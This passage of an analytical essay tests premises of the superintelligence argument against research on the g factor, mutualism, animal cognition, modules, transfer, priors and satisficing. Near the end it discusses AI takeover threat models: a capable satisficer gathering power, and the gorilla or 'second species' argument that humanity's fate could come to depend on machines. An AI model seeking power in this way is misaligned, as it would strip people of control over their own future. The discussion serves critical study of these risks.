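People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Alexander's correlation between verbal and mathematical SAT scores is one example. Early in the 20th century, the psychologist Charles Spearman suggested that a single "mental energy" explained the pattern.

The g factor is a statistical summary of these correlations. To extract it, researchers give many people a set of tests and work out the correlation between every pair. They then look for the one weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the simplest version of the calculation gives:

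share of variance captured = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

- n is the number of tests.
- r is the correlation between any two of them.

If ten tests all correlate with one another at one third, their first principal component, a common estimate of the general factor, accounts for (1 + 9 × 1/3) ÷ 10, or 40%, of the variation in scores. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report about 40% as the typical figure for people, while *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40–60%. The remaining variation is specific to narrower groups of abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability, or to single tests.

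According to Burkart and her co-authors, the g factor predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own. But it doesn't measure how general anybody's mind is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes a population, not an individual. In a population of identical clones, everyone would get the same scores, so there would be no correlations between tests and no g factor, even if each clone could learn both physics and cookery. In a species whose members could do only three things, g could be very strong if the same individuals were best at all three.

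The calculation also doesn't show what causes the correlations. Critics quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* object that any set of positively correlated tests will fit a model with a general factor, whether or not such a factor exists. Spearman's single cause is one possible explanation. Another is that each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. This idea has few supporters, partly because it implies that brain damage should usually impair many abilities at once, whereas the impairment is sometimes very specific.

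### Abilities that help one another

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, offers a third explanation, using lakes as an analogy. If a survey found that lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and a greater variety of plants, a statistician could extract a g factor for lakes. But no biologist would have to believe in a hidden quantity of lake energy, because water, plants and fish affect one another.

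Their proposal is that mental abilities do the same as a child grows up. A better memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism and describe it with an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
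- aᵢ sets how quickly the ability develops.
- Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, given the limits of the brain systems it uses.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

Each ability stops growing when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, where Kᵢ is its own limit and the sum is the contribution from the other abilities.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits were unrelated and the abilities did not interact, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When they gave each person related limits, as Spearman's explanation suggests, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. They then made the limits unrelated again but let every ability help every other a little (M = 0.05). The correlations were again about 0.5 and a single factor fitted well, although the simulation contained no general ability.

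For example, if all 16 limits are 3, every ability ends up at 12. If one person's limit for memory is 4 instead, her memory ends up at about 13.1 and each of her other 15 abilities at about 12.2. Another person might gain a similar advantage from a high limit for language. Both would look generally clever on a set of tests, though they would have no single underlying advantage in common.

In some cases the mutualism model and the single-factor model imply the same correlations, so test scores collected at one time cannot distinguish them, but scores collected over several years can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning with abstract patterns, and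 those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism accounted for these changes better than a single general factor did. The study covered only two abilities, and because it did not manipulate either, something else, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both gains.

The g factor therefore gives little support to the idea that each person has one general-purpose mechanism, but it doesn't count against the idea either. Correlations between people would look much the same if their abilities shared a mechanism and also helped one another. A similar caution applies to correlations between AI systems' benchmark scores.

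### General intelligence in other animals

Burkart and her co-authors reviewed the evidence for a general ability in other species, which would not depend on language, schooling or anything else that only humans have. Researchers have mostly tested mice, typically on five learning tasks that include navigating a maze, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. A mouse that does well at one task tends to do well at the others, and a single factor usually accounts for 30–40% of the variation in performance.

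That sounds very close to the human figure, but the two percentages are not comparable, because using only a few tests inflates the first factor's share of the variance. Five unrelated tasks would still give a first factor with 20% of the variance. If their average correlation were only 0.185, the formula above would give about 35%. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) found that average when they pooled 555 correlations from animal studies, and they called it "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals. At that correlation, an animal's performance on one task accounts for only about 3% of the variation on another.

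Two of the mouse experiments provide better evidence than the percentages. In one, mice with higher g scores were also better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. In another, g did not simply reflect fear, general activity or physical fitness. These results make it harder to dismiss g in mice as a by-product of calm or athletic animals doing well at everything.

Comparisons between species seem to give stronger evidence of general intelligence. Across 62 primate species, a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in how often researchers had reported innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food. Species with larger brains scored higher on it. But *A Modular Mind?*, which used results from 99 primates of seven species on 17 tasks, did not find a general factor. Burkart and her co-authors suspect that samples like this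 are too small to detect one. They may well be right, but then a failure to find general intelligence in apes would almost never count as evidence against their view.

In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object that g is a statistical abstraction, not a trait animals have, so it cannot explain how minds evolved. Their objection is strongest where correlations are the only evidence, and weaker for mice, where researchers have tied g to reasoning and attention. If those findings hold up, some ability to learn across domains is much older than humans. Human generality would then be an enlarged version of an ability common among mammals, which fits step 2 but would not establish that the enlargement gave humans control.

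### Evolved modules and the Wason selection task

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby are the best-known defenders of the view that minds consist largely of specialised mechanisms. They argue that when a species faces the same important problem for thousands of generations, natural selection should produce a dedicated solution, because it will be faster and more reliable than working out the answer afresh. They also argue that a purely general mechanism could not have solved the problems our ancestors faced.

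Burkart and colleagues, who draw on this work, list the difficulties of learning without built-in assumptions. Suppose a forager who has none hears a rustle in the grass. She has to decide which of the thousands of things she can see, hear and smell are relevant. Then she has to choose a response, and even a five-step plan with 100 options at each step gives 10 billion possibilities. She can't try many of them, because dangerous encounters are rare and a mistake might kill her. She has only a second or two to act. She also can't observe which responses help people to survive and have children in the long run.

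This is a convincing argument against a mind with no assumptions. Like the no free lunch theorem, though, it doesn't show that the assumptions must be built into a separate mechanism for each problem. A general learner with some guidance would be enough. For example, animals readily learn to connect a taste with later sickness, but not a sound with sickness. They could learn this through the same process they use for much else, with a bias about which connections to consider. Young animals can also narrow the possibilities by watching what their mothers eat and avoid. Burkart and colleagues think that this kind of guidance allowed general abilities to evolve without leaving animals helpless.

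Much of the disagreement about modules depends on how the word is defined. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's classic 1983 account, a module deals with one kind of information, works quickly and automatically, develops without explicit teaching, and cannot draw on whatever else the person knows. In an optical illusion, for example, two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Fodor thought that perception and language work this way but that general reasoning does not. Later writers use "module" more loosely, sometimes for any specialised learning system under central control. A mind made of such modules could be very versatile, so the claim that minds consist of modules need not conflict with general intelligence.

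The most famous evidence for a specialised mechanism in reasoning comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and are told that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

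People do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. They check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Familiarity with bars might explain this, so Cosmides wrote rules for invented societies, in which someone who takes a benefit must first meet a requirement. People still tended to look for those who took the benefit without meeting the requirement, even when she reversed the rule so that other cards were the logically correct choice. She concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, which works separately from any general grasp of logic.

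Fodor objected that the two versions are different tasks. In the version with letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true. In the bar version, they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it, which may be an easier problem for any reasoner. Dan Sperber and other psychologists argued that people choose the right cards whenever the story makes the rule-breaking combination seem relevant, and that rules that don't involve cheating can produce the same improvement.

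These objections leave the cheat detector as one explanation among several. The puzzles show that people reason better about some subjects than about others with a similar form, which is evidence against the view that human reasoning works the same way whatever the subject. But they can't show that the difference is inborn, because everyone who takes the test has spent a lifetime among people who make rules and punish those who break them, and could have learned to spot cheats through practice.

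### Ferrets that saw with the auditory cortex

If evolution had fixed the function of each part of the brain, giving one part the wrong input should make it useless. von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested this in ferrets in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*. Signals from the eye normally reach the visual cortex through a relay deep in the brain, and signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through a different relay. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how surgeons can reroute the eye's signals in a newborn animal by cutting the nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory relay and damaging one of the eye's usual targets. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory relay, which passes their signals on to the auditory cortex.

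A rewired ferret might react to light but still experience it as a noise. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how the researchers tested this by rewiring only one half of each ferret's brain. The ferrets learned to go left when a light reached the normal half and right when they heard a sound. When a light then reached the rewired half, they went left, the response they had learned for light.

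A little normal visual wiring might have survived on the rewired side, so the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay there. The ferrets still responded to lights as lights, but they lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. This is strong evidence that tissue that would normally have processed sound was processing visual input.

Other experiments looked at how the rewired tissue was organised. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the tissue contained an orderly map of the retina, where a normal ferret has a map of sound frequencies. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found groups of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, a typical feature of the visual cortex.

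*Against cortical reorganisation* accepts the result of the ferret experiment but disputes the usual interpretation. The animals only had to notice a light, which is much less than normal sight requires. On this reading, the auditory cortex kept its usual function of detecting signals, which now came from the eye. The researchers who ran the experiment had themselves suggested that the auditory and visual cortex may process their inputs in similar ways.

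That interpretation does little to weaken the idea of a broadly applicable learner, which may be just what results when many areas of cortex process whatever reaches them in similar ways. The greater limitation is that a newborn ferret's senses are very different from an adult human's reasoning. A large area of cortex could adapt to different inputs while other structures, which the surgeons left alone, determined what the animal noticed and wanted. The experiment is good evidence that the function of sensory areas is not fixed before birth, but much weaker evidence about how people learn subjects such as accountancy.

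### Whether a skill in one domain helps in another

If practice strengthened a single general capacity, learning chess should make people better at mathematics. Psychologists call this effect far transfer. People who play chess or an instrument do tend to score well on mental tests, but children who already score well may be more likely to take up chess and persist with it. To test for far transfer, researchers therefore need to train one group, leave a similar group untrained, and compare them afterwards.

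Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have published meta-analyses of studies on chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They conclude that training improves the practised skill and closely related ones but has little effect on distant abilities. Apparent benefits to distant abilities shrink or vanish in better-designed studies, where the comparison group also does something new and engaging. Without such a group, children might improve because they enjoy the attention or expect to do better.

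Working memory should be the most promising ability to train, because its average correlation with g is 0.72. Burkart and colleagues are more hopeful about such training than Sala and Gobet. They write that it can raise general intelligence, though not every method works and people may only be learning better strategies for the tests. They also cite an experiment in which training raised g in mice, mainly by improving attention. But they did not review the human training studies as a whole, so Sala and Gobet's reading seems the safer conclusion about humans.

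The lack of far transfer is compatible with mutualism, even though mutualism depends on abilities helping one another. In the simulation described above, raising the limit for memory benefits each of the other abilities only a sixth as much as it benefits memory. The final levels also don't depend on where the abilities start, so a course that boosted memory without changing the underlying limit would bring no lasting gain. The simulation used made-up values, but it shows that large correlations between people can exist alongside very little transfer from training.

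Weak far transfer means that learning chess gives people little advantage in learning algebra. They can still learn algebra by studying it, so the finding doesn't show that people are narrow learners. Much of what a strong player acquires is knowledge of chess positions, which no learning mechanism, however general, could make useful for solving equations. The results do rule out the idea that any demanding activity strengthens general intelligence.

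### A video game without familiar clues

People often seem to learn a new task almost at once, possibly because they already know most of the solution. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much players rely on such prior knowledge. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, collects a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing how it worked. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The only instructions were to use the arrow keys and to finish as quickly as possible.

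| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects drawn as misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
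| All of these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But this kind of specific knowledge mattered less than two very general assumptions, that things that stand out from the background are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Turning the screen on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the time to finish the game only to about 3 minutes, and reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

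To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave smaller versions to a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the uses of platforms and ladders made no significant difference to the program. Only removing visual similarity slowed it down, by roughly half, probably because the assumption that similar-looking things are similar was built into its design. People therefore found the altered games harder mostly because they could no longer rely on their assumptions.

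The same assumptions can mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and headed straight for the princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The experiment strongly supports Chollet's claim that human skill at new tasks depends on priors, but it doesn't show that the priors are inborn. Some, such as the knowledge that keys open doors, must be learned. Dubey and colleagues note that babies seem to have a basic notion of an object by two months, start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise particular kinds of object quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. The assumptions that appear earliest were also the ones that mattered most in the game. This is consistent with people starting with a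 little inborn knowledge and learning a great deal more, though the order in which the assumptions appear can't prove it.

The experiment also doesn't show that people are poor learners without their priors. Many gave up on the hardest version, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute figure may understate how hard it was. But those who persisted finished it, often by memorising the route. In a simpler pair of games, disguising the objects raised the average number of key presses people needed from 3,000 to 6,500, while the learning program needed about 4 million for either. People were therefore still about 600 times as efficient as the program when the objects were disguised. They kept other priors, such as the expectation that a game has a goal, so we can't tell how much of their remaining advantage came from priors and how much from a better way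 of learning.

### How broad learning and narrow skills fit together

Someone learning chess uses all of these. She assumes, without being told, that pieces of the same shape move in the same way and that her opponent wants to win. These assumptions let her learn the rules from very few examples. At first she has to think about every move. After some years she sees at a glance that a position is dangerous, and cannot help seeing it. By then her skill has most of the outward signs of one of Fodor's modules, although humans did not evolve to play chess.

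Burkart and colleagues call such a skill a secondary module, which a person builds through learning and practice. Primary modules develop in much the same way in every member of a species. This difference explains how a broad ability to learn can produce narrow skills. An expert's speed and ease depend on having practised one particular thing, so there is no reason to expect them to carry over to another. An adult's skill can therefore be fast, automatic and confined to one subject without having evolved for that subject.

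The experiments make most sense if people combine strong priors, broad learning and narrow skills. Yudkowsky is right that human learning extends well beyond the problems our ancestors faced, and Chollet is right that it is so fast because people start with assumptions that suit our world. Neither point requires learning to come from a single mechanism, and the evidence on humans is consistent with several mechanisms working together.

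Step 1 of the superintelligence argument holds if it is about what people can learn to do. Given time, teaching and a problem that resembles the world they know, people can become competent in a very wide range of subjects, though they have to learn most of them separately. Step 3 is harder to interpret, because a machine could have "more" of this capacity in several ways. It could start with better assumptions, learn faster from each example, or carry more over from one subject to the next. People are bad at carrying learning over between subjects, so a machine that did it well would differ from us in kind as well as in degree.

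## Whether people optimise at all

People might be able to learn almost any subject without being optimisers. Calling someone an optimiser can mean three things. If a woman drives to work by the fastest route every day, it can mean that describing her as minimising her travel time predicts which way she turns. It can also mean that she found the route by comparing alternatives, rather than by copying a neighbour, for example. Or it can mean that saving time is a stable goal of hers, which also shapes how she shops and organises her work. If roadworks closed her usual route, she would soon find the next fastest if she compares alternatives, but she might be stuck if she had only copied a neighbour.

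### Describing choices as maximising

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement uses to argue that efficient agents act as if they had a utility function, concerns only the description. It is about choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it applies to anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
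- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third lottery to the same gamble with B in place of A.

Every outcome has a utility for such a person, and she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

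People often break these conditions. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) greater than u(3,000), which contradicts the first, so no utilities can satisfy both preferences.

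An observer could still describe these choices as maximising something by treating "nothing, when I could have had 3,000 for certain" as a separate outcome, worse than plain nothing. But with enough such distinctions, any behaviour maximises something, which was Hanson's objection about the coin flips. The claim that people's choices maximise something is therefore false if outcomes are just sums of money, and nearly trivial if outcomes can be anything.

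Even if someone's choices fit the theorem perfectly, we couldn't tell from that how she makes them. One investor might multiply probabilities by utilities while another follows a list of instructions, and if the list is good enough, they make the same choices. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, point out that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Nor can we infer from choices that violate the theorem's conditions that someone isn't trying to optimise, because a third investor who tries to calculate expected utilities but makes mistakes may violate all of them.

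### Simon's alternative

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people calculate as the standard theory of rational choice says they do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955), he listed what the theory requires: a definite value for every possible outcome, a consistent ranking of them all, and often a probability for each. He saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

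In Simon's alternative, called satisficing, the chooser sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. The aspiration level rises if acceptable options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

Such a rule can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a person has to consider. Simon estimated that, in the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each player. When he looked only for a clearly winning position and checked whether the opponent could prevent it, he had fewer than 100 lines to examine in the two positions he tested.

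An obvious objection is that a seller who is happy with $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one by one, and the seller must accept or reject each before she sees the next, so she can't compare them all and choose the highest.

### When "good enough" is the best rule

The house sale also shows that satisficing and optimising can be the same thing. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look at a new offer costs 0.02. If the seller has an offer of v, the next one beats it with probability 1 − v, and beats it by (1 − v)/2 on average when it does. Another look is therefore worth (1 − v)²/2 to her. She should keep looking while this exceeds the cost c, so she should stop at the value of v where the two are equal:

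(1 − v)² ÷ 2 = c, which gives v = 1 − √(2c) = 1 − √0.04 = 0.8

*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, derives this rule and proves that it is still the best rule if the seller can go back to earlier offers. The table compares it with other acceptance levels.

| Lowest offer she accepts | Average number of looks | Average price | Average cost of looking | Average net gain |
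|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

A seller who takes the first offer of at least 0.8 is satisficing, and no other rule gives her a higher average gain. Holding out for nearly the highest possible price would leave her much worse off. The threshold doesn't need to be exact, since any value from 0.6 to 0.9 earns at least 94% of the maximum average gain.

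Lieder and Griffiths extend this reasoning to thinking itself. They call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best use of its limited time and computing ability. For a single decision, the resource-rational method is the h that maximises:

expected utility of the result of using h − expected cost of using h

Here h is any method a human brain can carry out. Its cost includes the time and attention it takes away from other decisions. A quick rule that is sometimes wrong can therefore be better than a slow one that is always right.

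Simon had foreseen part of this and found it unsatisfying. He worked out the best acceptance price in an appendix, and noted that the calculation requires almost complete information about the offers likely on every later day. A seller without that information would start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust, without calculating probabilities. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve the optimisation problem in their heads. They think evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it already, leaving people with simple rules that work. If so, the optimising happened before the decision, and the person deciding just applies the result.

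They also write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. If a prediction fails, their method lets researchers revise the assumed limits of the mind and try again. This is reasonable when separate evidence supports the new limits. Without such evidence, researchers could make almost any mistake look optimal by adjusting the assumed effort of thinking.

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) reports an experiment that comes closer to a test. Students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. The 22 students in the basic version missed the largest sum almost 38% of the time and lost 17% of the money available. In another version, with 76 students, the computer paid each student whatever she had selected at a random, unannounced moment. Most students worked through the options one at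 a time and stopped when they found one above a fixed level, much as Simon had proposed.

In the second version, the longer a student searched, the less likely it was that a better choice would count, so the best rule was to become less demanding over time rather than keep to a fixed level. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that students did this. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many situations, without adjusting it to this one.

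Job seekers show the opposite mismatch. Standard models imply that the lowest wage a person will accept should stay constant, like the 0.8 in the example. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, report strong evidence that it falls as people search. This could still be sensible if their savings run low or they discover good jobs are rarer than they thought.

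### How people do on hard problems

Finding the best option can be hard even when someone can see every option. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most value into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every case quickly as the number of items grows.

A natural approach is the greedy method, which takes the item with the most value per kilogram, then the next best that fits, and so on. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg. A lamp weighs 6 kg and is worth $9, while a clock and a radio each weigh 5 kg and are worth $7. The greedy method takes the lamp, at $1.50 a kilogram, and then has no room for either of the others. The best choice is the clock and the radio, which are worth $14 together.

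In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems on a computer, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. The computer added up the weights and values for them. Participants earned more the closer their knapsack's value came to the best possible.

| | Found the best bag | Average value, compared with the best bag |
|---|---|---|
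| People | 37.4% of attempts | 97.4% |
| Random choice | about 10% | 85.3% |

The figure for finding the best bag at random assumes as many tries as people made, about 14 different bags per attempt. The average problem had 1,381 ways to fill the bag, so people could not have been checking them all. They tended to start with the greedy method and then swap items, and were reluctant to remove anything they had packed early. They succeeded less often on problems that needed more trial and error before the greedy method could complete the solution. A standard computer algorithm also needs more steps on those problems.

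People clearly searched for better bags, and they closed about four fifths of the gap between a randomly packed bag and the best one. They usually missed the best bag, but the payments gave them little reason to care about the last few per cent. Nearly a third of those who found the best bag on their first attempt missed it on the second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that people mostly did not realise they had found it. Their inference seems too strong, since more than two thirds found it again, but some people evidently reached the optimum without knowing it.

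The results fit satisficing imperfectly. On average, people kept searching long after their bags had stopped improving, whereas someone content with "good enough" would have stopped. They weren't aiming for an impossible standard either, because they almost never used all their time. Still, someone in the middle of a search cannot know that the next twenty swaps will achieve nothing.

Murawski and Bossaerts argue that such results also refute the claim that people choose "as if" they were optimising. If nobody can find the best option, they say, people's preferences are in effect incomplete, and the theorem does not apply. But anyone can compare two bags by looking at their total values. People in this experiment had complete preferences but failed to find the option they ranked highest, so their choices did not maximise. Simon's example of a person choosing between a job with a better salary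 and one in a better climate is a more convincing case of incomplete preferences, because she may have no common scale for comparing salary with climate.

People look better at optimising in *Bayesian optimization explains human active search* (Borji and Itti, 2013). In one experiment, 23 students, none of them studying mathematics or engineering, tried to find the highest point of a hidden curve in as few clicks as possible. Each click revealed the curve's height at one point. Over 25 curves, the students found the peak 74% of the time, with an average of 12.8 clicks. If success and a low number of clicks count equally, they beat all 24 standard algorithms in the comparison. One algorithm found the peak more often but used more than twice as many clicks.

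The comparison may not have been quite fair to the algorithms. Reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, noted that people could guess from a point's position on the screen whether the peak was much higher. The experimenters had shifted the curves up and down to prevent this, but admitted that some information remained. Another reviewer objected that the algorithms' stopping rules did not count each extra click as a drawback.

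The students' success also depended on the shape of the curve. They found the peak every time on two of the smooth curves, where the height at one point was a clue to the height nearby. They found it only 26% of the time when the curve was flat except for a single spike, which offers no such clue. They averaged 16.5 clicks on that curve, and the same number of random clicks would land close enough about 28% of the time. The students therefore did no better than chance on the spike, as the no free lunch theorem would suggest.

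The students' clicks most resembled the choices made by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses every point seen so far to estimate the whole curve and then picks the most promising place to look next. A reviewer warned against concluding that the students' minds worked the same way. The algorithm describes where people click, but they may choose those places by some other process.

### Fresh searches and stored answers

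Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes two mechanisms, direct and amortised optimisation. In direct optimisation, a system generates possible answers to a problem, evaluates them and picks the best it has found. In amortised optimisation, it has already learned which responses suit which situations, and it reuses them. The name comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over many years of use. If a courier takes 5 minutes to work out a route and 5 seconds to recall it, planning 100 identical trips afresh takes her over 8 hours, while planning the route once and recalling it for the other 99 trips takes about 13 minutes.

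Direct and amortised optimisers can behave identically until the goal or the time available changes. Given a new goal, a direct optimiser can immediately start searching for ways to achieve it, and extra time usually improves its answer. An amortised optimiser responds quickly, but its responses suit the old goal and improve little with more time. A chess master uses both methods. She recognises promising moves from experience, then calculates where a few of them lead.

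Most of what people do in a day is amortised, such as tying a shoelace, which they do without searching through possible ways to do it. But people can also search directly when a choice is new and important. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, a neuroscience paper from 2023, describes slow decisions such as whether to buy a house as attempts to find good solutions to hard combinatorial problems. People in the knapsack experiment did this on a small scale, and did it badly partly because their memory was limited.

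Natural selection supplies other stored answers. According to Tooby and Cosmides, organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue reproductive fitness. A taste for sugar spread among our ancestors because those who sought out ripe fruit tended to leave more descendants. Those descendants inherited the taste, but not a wish to have more descendants. People surrounded by cheap sweets still want sugar, even when it harms them. Many people also use contraception, and very few men compete to donate to sperm banks. Both facts would be hard to explain if people were trying to have as many offspring as possible.

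The use of contraception is strong evidence that people don't optimise for fitness, but weak evidence that they don't optimise at all. A couple who use contraception so that they can afford a house may cut their spending, change jobs and learn about mortgages, all for that one goal. Few animals, if any, do anything comparable.

It is less clear that such goals are stable. The adaptations that shape human motives evolved in response to different problems, and hunger, affection and the desire for status often conflict. Goals also change with experience. Simon remarked that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". The couple might sell the house after moving in and finding that they dislike gardening. People can pursue a goal across domains for years, but it is hard to find a single goal that explains a person's behaviour over a lifetime.

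### How much optimisation the argument needs

The argument about superintelligence requires only that people reach outcomes that rank high among those possible, even if not the best, in enough domains to overcome their rivals. A hunter who settles for a good-enough trap still catches the animal. Someone who packs the 20th best of 1,381 bags has achieved about 6 of the 10 bits of optimisation available. The fact that people satisfice therefore does little to refute step 1, unless their standards are so low that almost anything meets them.

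For step 5, a machine that stopped at "good enough" would have less reason to gather power than one that always wanted more. But a satisficer's standards depend on how hard they are to meet. In the house-selling example, cutting the cost of a look from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the best acceptance level from 0.8 to 0.98. Simon's sellers also raise their aspirations when good offers come easily. A more capable satisficer could therefore behave very much like a maximiser, and the human example offers no assurance that its demands would stay modest.

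Defenders of step 1 can also reply that institutions and deliberate planning optimise where individuals do not. The knapsack experiment supports this. The average participant tried 3.6% of the possible combinations, while all 20 together tried 42.1%. In every problem, at least one person found the best bag quickly, so someone who had collected everyone's answers could have picked the most valuable each time. Murawski and Bossaerts cite an earlier study with 124 people in which markets, which spread information through prices, did better on these problems than prizes or patents.

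Planning tools help individuals in a similar way. Ten items allow only 1,024 combinations, so a person with a spreadsheet can check them all and be certain of the answer. Institutions can also keep the same goal for longer than their members do. If an engineer leaves a space programme halfway through, her replacement will continue with the same rocket.

Institutions have limits too. Simon intended his theory for organisations as well as individuals, and he noted that members of a group may want different things. Suppose three partners are choosing a site for a shop. From best to worst, one ranks the sites A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each partner's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so the firm's choices may not maximise anything.

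Groups therefore optimise best when their members share a goal and can measure progress towards it, as when engineers try to make an engine use less fuel. They then achieve results that no unaided person could, often by direct search. This supports step 1 if "humans" means people working together with records and tools, but much less if it means individual minds.

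## What human impact on other species shows

Gorillas depend on human decisions, whether human power comes from individual minds, institutions or inherited techniques. The worry in step 4 of the superintelligence argument is Russell's gorilla problem, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the central passage, in which Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

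### The argument from gorillas

Bostrom uses the same example. According to the Oxford Martin School's page on *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a superintelligent machine. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) calls this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. All three versions are arguments by analogy:

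1. The known case: humans are more intelligent than gorillas, and the fate of gorillas depends on humans.
2. The feature said to matter: gorillas depend on humans because of the difference in intelligence, since gorillas are stronger.
3. The new case: superintelligent machines would be much more intelligent than humans.
4. The conclusion: the fate of humans would depend on those machines.

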